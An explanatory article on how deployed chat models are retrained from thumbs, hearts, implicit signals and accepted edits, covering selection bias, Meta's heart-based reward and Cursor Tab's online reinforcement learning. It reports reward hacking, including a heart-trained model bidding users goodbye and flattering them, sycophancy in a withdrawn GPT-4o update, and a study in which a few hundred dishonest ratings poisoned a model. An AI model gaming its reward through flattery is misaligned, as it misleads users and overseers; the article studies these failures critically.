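# Improving Deployed Chat Models from User Feedback, and How Far the Improvements Generalise

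## What user feedback is and how a deployed chat model is updated

User feedback on a chat model is any evidence from ordinary use of whether a response was good. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a heart reaction or a written complaint. Implicit feedback is behaviour that suggests a judgement, such as keeping an edit, asking the same thing again, correcting the model or leaving. Companies that run chat models can collect both, look for recurring mistakes, and train the next version to make fewer of them.

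Suppose a user asks how many days it is from 28 February to 3 March 2028, and the model answers three. The right answer is four, because 2028 is a leap year, so the user presses the thumbs-down button under the response.

Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down does not immediately change the model. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that interprets them. The weights stay the same until the company trains the model again. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the click allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. OpenAI excludes business customers' conversations by default. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user rates a Claude response, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the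 user's ID, and may use it for analysis, research or training.

The stored record contains a question, a wrong answer and a single mark against that answer. It does not contain the correct answer, four, or show what the user disliked, since the same mark could mean that the answer was too curt. An analyst may count the record among other complaints about dates, and somebody may then write correct examples for the next round of training. The mark may also become one of many thousands of labels in a dataset, or be used only to compare two versions of the model, or nobody may look at it again. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that whether such data trains a future model or only helps to evaluate one depends on the application.

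### The stages of training

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early guesses are close to random. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly so that likely continuations get higher probabilities. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert shows one large base model continuing a sentence about the president of the United States in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and scraps of web-page data. A model that has gone through the later stages gives the name and the dates of the presidency, then stops.

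Those later stages are called post-training, and supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. People or existing models write good responses to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate those responses word by word. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million. To fix the leap-year answer this way, somebody has to supply the right response for the model to imitate.

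Judging a response is often easier than writing one, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would judge a response and to output that prediction as a single number. The training data are usually comparisons in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one the higher score. It can also learn from ratings of single responses, such as thumbs up or down, by estimating the probability that a response would get a thumbs-up. The trained reward model can score responses that no person has seen, so a small amount of user feedback can influence millions of training steps.

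In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In practice, training uses several scores at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company weighs: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Some tasks don't need a predicted judgement because a program can check the answer. For example, a calendar program can check an answer to a question about dates and award a point if it is correct. This kind of score is called a verifiable reward.

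### The objective and the penalty for drift

The standard objective of this stage fits on one line:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the training collection *D*, and *y* is a response. The policy, π, is the model being trained, which gives each possible response a probability. The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) is the response's score, and 𝔼 denotes an average over prompts and over the responses the policy writes. The reference model, π with the subscript "ref", is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the logarithm of the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference's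 probability for it, averaged over many responses the policy writes. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows large when the policy favours responses that the reference would hardly ever produce. The weight β sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement.

Suppose the reference model answers "three" 90 per cent of the time and "four" 10 per cent of the time, and the reward is 1 for "four" and 0 for "three". The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each response's old probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so they add up to one. With β at 1, the probability of "four" rises only to about 23 per cent. With β at 0.25, it reaches about 86 per cent. A response with an old probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, so this kind of training amplifies what the model already does occasionally.

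The penalty keeps the policy close to an older, worse model mainly because the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026), which uses the same objective, treats the true quality of a response as an unknown function that training can consult only through a limited number of noisy readings. If a policy is optimised hard enough, it finds responses that score well for bad reasons, which is called reward hacking. The penalty limits this by restricting how far the policy can move from the older model. It also protects abilities that the reward does not measure. But the penalty does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, so a large β blocks both.

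Current recipes repeat and rearrange these stages. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then training a single final model to match all of them. Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 on more than ten. In such a system, a fix to date arithmetic might start in one specialist and reach users only after the final model is trained to match it.

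The result is a candidate for release. OpenAI describes testing many small adjustments separately, combining them into one model, and putting that model through fixed test sets, safety checks and long conversations with experienced staff. The last step is an A/B test, in which some users get the new model and the company compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. Thumbs ratings are one of the measures, so a thumbs-down can be used to train one version and can count against the next. OpenAI also used thumbs ratings as a direct reward signal in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered users. Each update combines many changes, so if a new version finally answers "four", that does not show that the click contributed.

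### Early history

Researchers were training chatbots on their own conversations before ChatGPT. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a "self-feeding" chatbot that estimated from each reply whether its partner was satisfied. If so, the partner's reply became an example to imitate; if not, the bot apologised, asked what it should have said, and later trained on the answer. Its "users" were paid crowdworkers. With 20,000 ordinary training examples, the added material raised the bot's accuracy at picking the right reply out of twenty from 30.3 to 39.7 per cent. With the full 131,000, accuracy rose only from 44.7 to 46.3 per cent. Meta then released a bot to the public, and *BlenderBot 3* (2022) already specified that training would run in successive large batches, with no updating during conversations. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving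 Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used data from that deployment to train BlenderBot 3x. Evaluators rated 94.4 per cent of its responses good, against 85.3 per cent for its predecessor. The 2019 bot chose its replies from a stored list, and BlenderBot was built for small talk, so these percentages don't show how much feedback improves a present-day model.

### How users differ from paid annotators

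Most of what developers know about training on human judgement comes from work with paid annotators. Annotators judge responses to prompts that the developer has chosen or approved, often comparing two responses side by side, and follow long instructions that cover priorities and difficult cases. This work is expensive, and Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs around $500,000. Users, by contrast, judge a single response to their own question by their own standards, and don't have to explain their judgement.

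Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue from this that annotators represent users poorly once a product has a very large and varied audience. Their system at Meta still used feedback from both groups. One reward model learned from users' heart reactions, and two others, for helpfulness and safety, learned from annotators. Each reward model had its own set of prompts.

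Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge BlenderBot messages that users had already marked. The crowdworkers rated as good about 90 per cent of the messages users had liked, 38 per cent of those users had called off topic, and 53 per cent of those users had called nonsensical. A reward model trained on some 94,000 user reactions reached 80.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.8 per cent for one trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels and 89.2 per cent for one trained on the crowdworker labels and filtered user reactions. Part of the gap between the first two models reflects disagreement between users and annotators rather than error by users, because the test set consisted of messages on which three annotators agreed.

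Users can judge some things that annotators cannot, and vice versa. The user knows what the question meant and may find out later whether the advice worked, while an annotator has time to check facts. In the leap-year case, the user happened to know the right answer, but a user who did not might well have thanked the model for "three".

### How far a repair reaches

Suppose that the next version answers "four". It should at least show same-failure generalisation, which means that the repair works on new prompts that would have triggered the same failure. The model should count correctly from 27 February to 5 March 2032. It should also still answer "three" for 28 February to 3 March in 2027, and in 2100, which is not a leap year under the calendar's rule for century years. A model that has merely learned to add a day near the end of February would get the 2032 count right but the 2027 and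 2100 counts wrong.

Near transfer means that training on one task improves performance on other tasks of the same kind. After training on counting days across February, the model might get better at finding the weekday of a date or counting the working days in a month, without training on either.

Far transfer means improvement on tasks of a different kind. It would occur, for example, if the same practice also helped the model find the bug in a short program or notice that an exception in a contract applies to the case at hand.

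Deciding whether two tasks are of different kinds takes judgement, so the claim that a model "generalises" means little until the reader knows which tasks the testers used. The comparison matters as much, because testers can credit the date practice with a gain in programming only if they have a second model that had the same update without that practice.

### What a reasoning habit is

A fact about 29 February cannot help a model find a bug in a program, so if far transfer happens, it must come from something more general. The usual candidate is a reasoning habit, which is a general procedure, such as checking an answer or splitting a problem, that a model uses without being told to. Many current models write out their working before they answer, which makes such procedures partly visible.

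*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) studied four cognitive behaviors: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) shows how to count them by having a language model classify each reasoning step using written definitions. A step counts as verification if it checks an already computed result against a known condition. It counts as backtracking only if it abandons a failed approach and tries another, not if it just moves on to the next calculation.

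Counting how often a behaviour appears is not enough, because a model can write "let me check" and check nothing. Adding or removing the behaviour and measuring the effect on results gives better evidence. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, a small amount of fine-tuning on the four behaviours enabled models that had lacked them to make large gains from reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the behaviours cause improvement. The models were tested on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and the paper does not establish which behaviours matter for coding or creative writing.

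For the leap-year model, the evidence would have to come from tasks that don't involve dates. After training only on dates, the model should more often test its own programs without being asked, and more of those programs should be correct. The improvement should shrink when an experimenter removes the checking steps from the model's reasoning.

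## Which signals users leave and who leaves them

Most people read an answer and leave no rating, unlike the user who marked the leap-year answer wrong. A company that wants to learn from its users therefore has a small set of ratings from unrepresentative people, plus whatever it can infer from ordinary behaviour.

### How often users react

Users of Meta's AI assistant can press and hold a response to add a heart, and Han and colleagues report that about 0.1 per cent of the assistant's messages receive one. Ratings were far more common in the 2022 public trial of BlenderBot 3, where Xu and colleagues counted a thumbs-up on 2.3 per cent of the bot's messages and a thumbs-down on 2.2 per cent. Those ratings appeared in 19 per cent of conversations and came from 31 per cent of users, so a feedback rate means little without its unit. The setting matters too, because BlenderBot was a research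 project and the people who tried it may have been more willing than most to help.

Another figure, that 1 to 3 per cent of users give ratings, has weaker support. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) takes it from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models from user dissatisfaction, but neither paper measured it. The nearest citation in *DRIFT* is for the remark that most users are passive, and it points to a May 2024 blog post from Nebuly, which sells analytics for chat products. By February 2025 the notice for a Nebuly talk, AI Accelerator Institute's *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (2025), put the share below 1 per cent. The figure is a vendor's rule of thumb and too weakly supported to plan a data budget around.

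Many more users react in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the user messages in 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models, and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. Their definition is broad enough that asking the model to label an axis on a plot counts as a complaint about the plot. *DRIFT* uses GPT-4's labels for about 89,000 conversations from the same collection, of which only 12 per cent showed dissatisfaction and 5 per cent satisfaction. The two counts differ mostly in what qualifies as feedback, but complaints far outnumber praise in both.

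Users leave some signals without typing any feedback. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) recorded whether users of Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger sent another message within ten minutes. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat copying as requiring two things: the user likes the answer, and it is the kind of answer that this user would copy. People paste facts into documents but rarely copy small talk, even when they enjoy it. Copying an answer is therefore fairly good evidence that the user approved of it, but not copying it is poor evidence of dislike.

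The table sets the main signals side by side. A dash means that none of these studies gives a rate.

| Signal | How common | When it arrives | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | About 4.5% of BlenderBot 3 messages (Xu and colleagues) | At once, or at the end of the conversation | The user liked or disliked something | Which part, or whether the facts were right |
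| Emoji reactions | Hearts on about 0.1% of Meta AI messages (Han and colleagues) | Often on a closing message | The user found the response pleasant or moving | Accuracy; an answer without a heart may be excellent |
| Written comments | No more common than thumbs where the comment box opens after a click | Just after the click | What the user thought was wrong | Whether the user was right |
| Regenerated answers | – | Within seconds or minutes | The user wanted another attempt | Whether the first answer was bad or the user was curious |
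| Copied or kept text | –; depends on the task | Minutes, or longer for edits | The text was good enough to use | Anything much about text that nobody copied |
| Follow-up messages | From 17% of conversations to 30 of 34 second messages, depending on the definition | The next turn | What was missing, often in the user's words | Whether the answer was at fault or the request was vague |
| Continuing | Known for every message | Within ten minutes, as Nie and colleagues define it | The user is still engaged | Whether the user is enjoying the chat or still waiting for a usable answer |
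| Returning another day | Known for every user the company can recognise | Days or weeks | The product as a whole is worth coming back to | Which answer was responsible |

Han and colleagues checked whether new Meta AI users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. After adjusting for first-day usage, they found that users who gave hearts or thumbs-up were more likely to return, and users who gave thumbs-down were less likely to. This helps explain why the team chose hearts as a training signal. But this is a correlation, and someone who already likes the product will probably both leave positive feedback and come back.

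### Who clicks, on what, and when

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users about giving feedback. More than three quarters were between 18 and 34, and 63 per cent were men. Recruitment may explain part of that skew, since the researchers advertised on forums for active ChatGPT users and screened a paid survey panel for people who had sent feedback. This recruitment also means the survey gives no estimate of how many users send feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that the feedback buttons invite quick verdicts on a single answer and leave no room for users to discuss it with each other. They add that people with little digital experience may be missing from the data.

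Feedback also varies by topic. Hearts on Meta AI cluster in emotional bonding with the assistant, recommendations and personal writing. Among Meta's AI characters, the ratio of positive to negative reactions differs widely between, for example, romantic role-play and requests for images. If role-play gets more praise per message than image requests, that may reflect the people and the mood more than the quality of the answers. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, similarly cautions that people who do one kind of work task may be harsher critics than people who do another. The study therefore used both thumbs and a language model's judgement of whether each conversation had completed the user's task, counting partial completion as failure.

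Feedback also depends on when a message comes in the conversation. Nie and colleagues noticed that users often give no thumbs-up to a character's clarifying question but give one to the concrete answer that follows, even though the question may have made the answer possible. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging thanks and good wishes. Han and colleagues saw the same thing in their data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. A click on the last message can also reflect how the whole conversation went.

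### Why more clicks do not remove the bias

Suppose that 80 per cent of a model's answers are good. Satisfied users click thumbs-up on 1 answer in 100, and dissatisfied users click thumbs-down on 1 in 10. Out of 1,000 answers, the 800 good ones produce 8 thumbs-up and the 200 bad ones produce 20 thumbs-down. The company sees 28 ratings, of which 29 per cent are positive. In general,

$$\text{positive share of ratings} = \frac{q\,a}{q\,a + (1-q)\,b}$$

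where *q* is the share of good answers, *a* is the rate at which satisfied users click, and *b* is the rate at which dissatisfied users click. The number of answers does not appear in the formula. With a million answers the company gets 28,000 ratings, and 29 per cent of them are still positive. More data gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

The company cannot detect the mistake from the counts alone either. Suppose instead that only half of the answers are good, and that satisfied users click 1.6 per cent of the time and dissatisfied users 4 per cent. A thousand answers again produce 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. The company would therefore see the same data from a mediocre model as from a good one whose dissatisfied users were much more likely to click than its satisfied users.

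BlenderBot 3 shows a gap of this kind. About half of its users' reactions were positive, but when Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers rate a sample of its messages, the crowdworkers judged 83 per cent good. Some of the difference is disagreement about what counts as good. A thumbs-up also carried little information, since crowdworkers approved of messages that users had liked only about 7 percentage points more often than messages that nobody had rated.

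*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tries to undo the distortion. Its software groups conversations by topic, estimates the share of good answers in each group, and averages the groups by their share of all conversations rather than their share of ratings. This stops topics whose users rate often from dominating the total. It does not help where unhappy users within a topic are more likely to rate, so the method also needs a rough assumption about how often thumbs-up arrive and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them.

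Morandi and Viswanathan tested this on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality and simulated users to give the ratings. The plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. The corrected estimate missed by 4 to 13 points, but versions without the rough assumption missed by 22 to 33, so most of the improvement came from outside knowledge. Morandi and Viswanathan say that operators can get this knowledge from their own feedback. The example above suggests caution, because raw counts depend on both how many answers are bad and how readily unhappy users click. Asking a random sample of users to rate an answer would be a safer source, provided that most of them reply. The paper also mentions a live system whose ratings implied 34 per cent quality when the true figure was 83, but the evidence for that case is the company's own earlier filing.

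Because of this bias, developers who use complaints to choose what to repair will prioritise the failures that most annoy the users who leave feedback, and will miss errors that users believe.

### Mouse movements and eye tracking

Chang and colleagues tested whether reading behaviour could substitute for the missing ratings. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who picked topics from Wikipedia, asked chat models at least three questions about each topic, and rated every answer before continuing. Some tasks showed one response, and others showed two from different models side by side. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and a webcam-based estimate of where the worker was looking. After excluding workers with poor tracking or careless work, the researchers had data from 59 people covering 1,336 questions, 695 of them with paired responses.

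The researchers then tried to predict which of the two responses a worker preferred, where chance accuracy was 50 per cent. Models given only the text were right about 55 per cent of the time, and larger ones did no better. A model that used mouse and gaze data reached 64 per cent. The most useful signals were how long people spent on a response and how far down they read, since people tend to finish responses they like. Accuracy fell to 61 per cent without the mouse data and to 63 per cent without the gaze data. The mouse data helped more because people have to scroll through long responses, so it tracks their reading.

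The 64 per cent accuracy is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the model. With all the features, accuracy was 61 per cent. The sample is also narrow, as 27 people completed 80 per cent of the tasks.

They also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. Another language model scored the results on a ten-point scale. Training on predictions from the text alone raised the average score by 0.12, while predictions that used mouse data but not eye data raised it by 0.35. Adding the eye data cut the gain to 0.19, which the researchers attributed to noise in the gaze recordings.

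Mouse movement therefore looks like a weak but real signal. Unlike an ordinary reward model, the predictor needs the reader's behaviour as an input, so it cannot score a response that nobody has read. A company would have to show people new responses in every round of training. These workers were also at a computer and had been told to evaluate the responses, whereas someone skimming an answer on a phone has no mouse to track.

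### Raters who try to corrupt the data

Some users may not rate honestly. Xu and colleagues ran a safety classifier over the BlenderBot conversations and labelled a conversation adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages. About a quarter of the conversations were adversarial. Crowdworkers judged 81 per cent of the liked messages in these conversations to be good, compared with 92 per cent in the rest. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users praised the model for going along with a request it should have refused. These users may not have meant to influence training, but rewarding whatever they praised will teach the model to comply with such requests.

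A deliberate attack is harder to spot. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies attackers who, like any user, control only their own prompts and ratings. They can only encourage or discourage what the model already writes. Even so, a few hundred dishonest ratings from contrived conversations measurably changed the model's behaviour in ordinary ones, and the change survived when the researchers mixed in honest ratings. Generalisation from narrow feedback can therefore harm the company. The scarcity of honest ratings makes the problem worse. At Meta AI's rate, users leave a few hundred hearts per several hundred thousand messages.

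Existing precautions mostly address rude or careless users. Xu and colleagues looked for ways to filter out noisy and hostile feedback. Han and colleagues left most adversarial examples in their training data and relied on a separate safety score to counteract them. Neither approach is clearly suited to a patient attacker whose conversations look ordinary. Nie and colleagues limit any single AI character to 3 per cent of the conversations they select, to keep the data varied. A similar limit per user account would restrict an attacker with one account, but not one with many.

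### Consent and privacy

Rating a response shares the whole conversation, which many users probably don't realise. At OpenAI, a rating also overrides an opt-out, so people who have opted out still appear in the data, but only through conversations in which they rated something. The company therefore trains on their strongest reactions and none of their ordinary use.

Implicit signals raise a different problem, because users who copy a paragraph or stop typing do not know that this counts as feedback. Research projects have handled consent differently. The BlenderBot trial was open only to adults in the United States who agreed to terms allowing Meta to release their conversations for research and promised to leave out personal information. Meta then removed identifying details before crowdworkers saw the text. Han and colleagues relied on the platform's general terms of service and worked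 with de-identified conversations. Nie and colleagues screened out high-risk identifiers before annotation and training.

Chang and colleagues asked their workers for consent, stored no video, and anonymised worker IDs before releasing the data. They warn that results like theirs could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without asking. Mouse tracking is more likely to be misused than eye tracking, because a web page can record mouse movements without a camera, a permission request, or any visible sign to the user.

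## Training on clicks, reactions and accepted edits

Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than users react to. Meta generated the missing scores with a reward model that predicts whether users will react to an answer with a heart. Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases each new version of its model to users within hours and trains on what those users do rather than on predictions.

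### How Meta turned hearts into a reward

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to users coming back. Of the reactions they compared, hearts had the strongest positive association with returning, ahead of thumbs-up. Hearts are rare, but Meta AI has enough users to collect them in large numbers.

The training set contained a million responses, of which 100,000 had received a heart. Each example consisted of up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the user's latest prompt, the response, and a label of 1 if the response had received a heart or 0 if it had not. In most cases, a 0 presumably means that the user gave no feedback, not that they disliked the response.

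Hearts made up 10 per cent of this set but only 0.1 per cent of real traffic, because the team deliberately added extra positive examples. With the natural proportions, a classifier could be right 99.9 per cent of the time by always predicting "no heart". The adjustment makes the predicted probabilities far too high, but this does little harm as long as training uses them only to compare responses.

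The classifier is a small Llama 3 model (8 billion parameters) whose last layer outputs one probability instead of the next word. The team tested it on 5,000 conversations from after the training period. It scored a response that got a heart above one that didn't 85 per cent of the time. But the two responses usually come from different conversations. Hearts are concentrated in goodbyes and companionship conversations, so a classifier can do well on this test by recognising the type of conversation. For reinforcement learning, it has to judge which of several answers to the same message is best, which is harder.

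Han and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which annotators had compared pairs of responses. They kept one response from each pair at random, labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 otherwise, and trained a classifier on these single responses. It ranked new pairs nearly as well as a model trained on the full comparisons, with a drop in accuracy of about 3 per cent. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than learning from heart reactions, because the prompt strongly predicts whether a response gets a heart. In the test, random selection made the label independent of the prompt, so the classifier could only learn from the quality of the response.

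Better evidence comes from ten earlier versions of Meta AI. Han and colleagues computed each version's average classifier score on the same 10,000 prompts and compared it with the change in hearts when that version went live. The correlation was 0.95, high enough that they suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less. However, none of the ten versions had been trained on the classifier's scores, and the correlation may not hold for a model that has.

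### The three rewards and the live test

The team started from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses, a reward model picked the best, and training made that response more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training ran for about 10,000 steps and took one to two days on 256 high-end processors. The team trained a baseline, a "moderate" and an "aggressive" version, which differed only in the weight on hearts. All three used a weight of 0.7 for the helpfulness reward and 0.3 for the safety reward. Meta then assigned users at random to one of the three, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

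| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The percentages in the third column look large because hearts are rare. In a million messages, the baseline would collect about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version about 1,100 and the aggressive version 1,280. The smaller gain is barely statistically significant at the usual threshold. The classifier's average scores predicted increases of about 18 and 33 per cent, which were somewhat too high but ranked the two versions correctly.

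The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent in the moderate version and 16 per cent in the aggressive one, but these percentages don't mean much because the score has no natural zero. Reward models of this type convert the difference between two scores into the chance that annotators prefer one response to the other. If the published averages are on the model's original scale, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the moderate version. These are a reward model's predictions, and nobody asked annotators to compare the final versions.

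When the team read the responses, the clearest change they saw was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Average length stayed within 2 per cent of the baseline. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users had already given the most hearts.

### The "bye" hack

Users often give a heart as they leave, so the classifier learned to associate farewells with hearts. In some conversations with the aggressive version, a user typed gibberish or "ok" and got a farewell at every turn. The paper reports no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, but this is too lenient. That version's use of "bye" nearly tripled, and one of its responses that the team selected from the comparison with the baseline answers a greeting by saying how nice it was to chat.

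The word "bye" accounts for little of the gain in hearts. Messages containing it received hearts at twice the average rate, and the aggressive version used it in about 2 more responses per 100 than the baseline did. Even if the word caused the extra hearts, it would have raised the total by only about 2 per cent, and the total rose by 28 per cent. The rest must have come from the warmer tone and perhaps from closing conversations in other words. Both heart-trained versions ended their responses with a question about half as often as the baseline.

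Hearts were chosen because people who gave them to the old model were more likely to return, but a model trained to attract hearts won't necessarily bring people back. A model that says goodbye to users who have just arrived might well make them less likely to return. The published results of the live test include heart counts but not whether users returned, and Han and colleagues list retention among the signals to explore later.

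The classifier was also poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. Its training data included hearts on factual answers, but users gave these hearts to answers they thought were correct. In the leap-year example, a warm "three" could easily outscore a curt "four". The team concluded that the classifier was probably useful only for tone and style, and recommended using it alongside separate checks on facts, safety and helpfulness.

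The training design allowed this because each reward applied to its own set of prompts. On the prompts used for the heart reward, a needless farewell was not penalised for being unhelpful. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when a response already scores well on helpfulness. A goodbye would then still be rewarded when the user is leaving, but not in reply to "hello". They left this for future work and instead tried several weights for the heart score and chose a low one.

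### Why another Meta team used reactions only to choose examples

Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's AI characters, were more cautious. They trained classifiers to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, give a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. Only the continuation and thumbs-up classifiers were reliable enough to keep, and even these had faults that made them unsafe to use as direct targets for reinforcement learning.

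Two of the faults come from when people click. Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, so the thumbs-up classifier learned to score long answers above clarifying questions. Many clicks come during the closing pleasantries, so it also learned to reward flattery. Nie and colleagues link this problem to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

The other faults come from the context of the response. If 90 per cent of reactions to romantic role-play are positive, against 50 per cent for image requests, a classifier can look accurate on test data by giving every role-play message 0.9 and every image 0.5, regardless of quality. Someone who has enjoyed ten messages will also probably approve of the eleventh, so the classifier learned to rely on the mood of the conversation instead of the latest response. A score that depends only on earlier turns is the same for every candidate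 response, so training can't use it to favour one over another.

The team also optimised one version of its model too far. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored the twelfth version's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, whereas successful versions had won between 50 and 65 per cent of such comparisons. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, scored the new version higher only 43.7 per cent of the time. In the A/B test, how regularly people used the characters barely changed, and active users used them 2.9 per cent less. Nie and colleagues don't separate the effect of the click classifiers from that of the rewards based on annotators' judgements, so the episode is evidence against optimising any learned reward too far. They now treat a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

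They therefore kept the click classifiers out of reinforcement learning and used them only to help select training examples through rejection sampling. In this method, a model writes several responses to each prompt from recent traffic. The reward model ranks them, with extra scores from the click classifiers, and the best response goes into the training set if it passes a threshold. The next version then learns to imitate these responses through supervised fine-tuning.

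A faulty score does less damage in Nie and colleagues' method, which chooses the best of four responses from existing models. This choice can make any response at most four times as likely and can never produce one that those models wouldn't write. Han and colleagues also chose the best of four, but they repeated the choice over thousands of steps with a model that kept changing, so small distortions could build up. Nie and colleagues rebuild the selected data once per model version and test each version before training the next.

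The team probably lost little by being cautious. In a small study, the two remaining click classifiers agreed closely with the reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, so they added little new information. The team still describes using such signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

### Cursor Tab and the value of staying silent

Cursor, which SpaceX acquired in 2026, has tried the more direct method on two products. The first, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit as they type and shows it as a suggestion, which they can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Users either accept each suggestion they see or don't, so their response is immediate and doesn't have to be predicted.

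A poor suggestion interrupts the programmer, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing. One solution is a separate filter. GitHub's Copilot had one in 2022 that used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15 per cent. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor built the decision into the model itself through its reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

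$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only when *p*, the probability that the user accepts the suggestion, is above 25 per cent, so a model that maximises the reward shows a suggestion only above that threshold. The company can choose any other threshold *t* by setting the reward to 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

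The training method is called a policy gradient. It estimates how to change the weights, θ, to raise the average reward, *J*:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\,R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is what the model does (a particular suggestion, or silence), and *R* is the reward. Probabilities must add up to one, so when training makes rejected suggestions less likely, something else becomes more likely, which in Tab's case is often silence.

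The average in the formula has to be over actions from the model being updated, known as on-policy data. After each update, the company needs new data from the new version. Cursor therefore built a system that releases a new version and collects its data in one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If both figures are relative to the old model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and users would accept 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to 487. The gain was therefore fewer interruptions for about the same number of accepted suggestions, which is what the reward encouraged.

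Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality. In a study of its users, Cursor notes that whether a user accepts an agent's edits depends on how well the edits match the user's intention and how readily that user applies generated code. Junior developers were more likely than senior ones to accept suggestions from Tab. Unless the company corrects for such differences, a model rewarded for acceptance will learn more about pleasing people who accept easily.

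### Composer and the five-hour cycle

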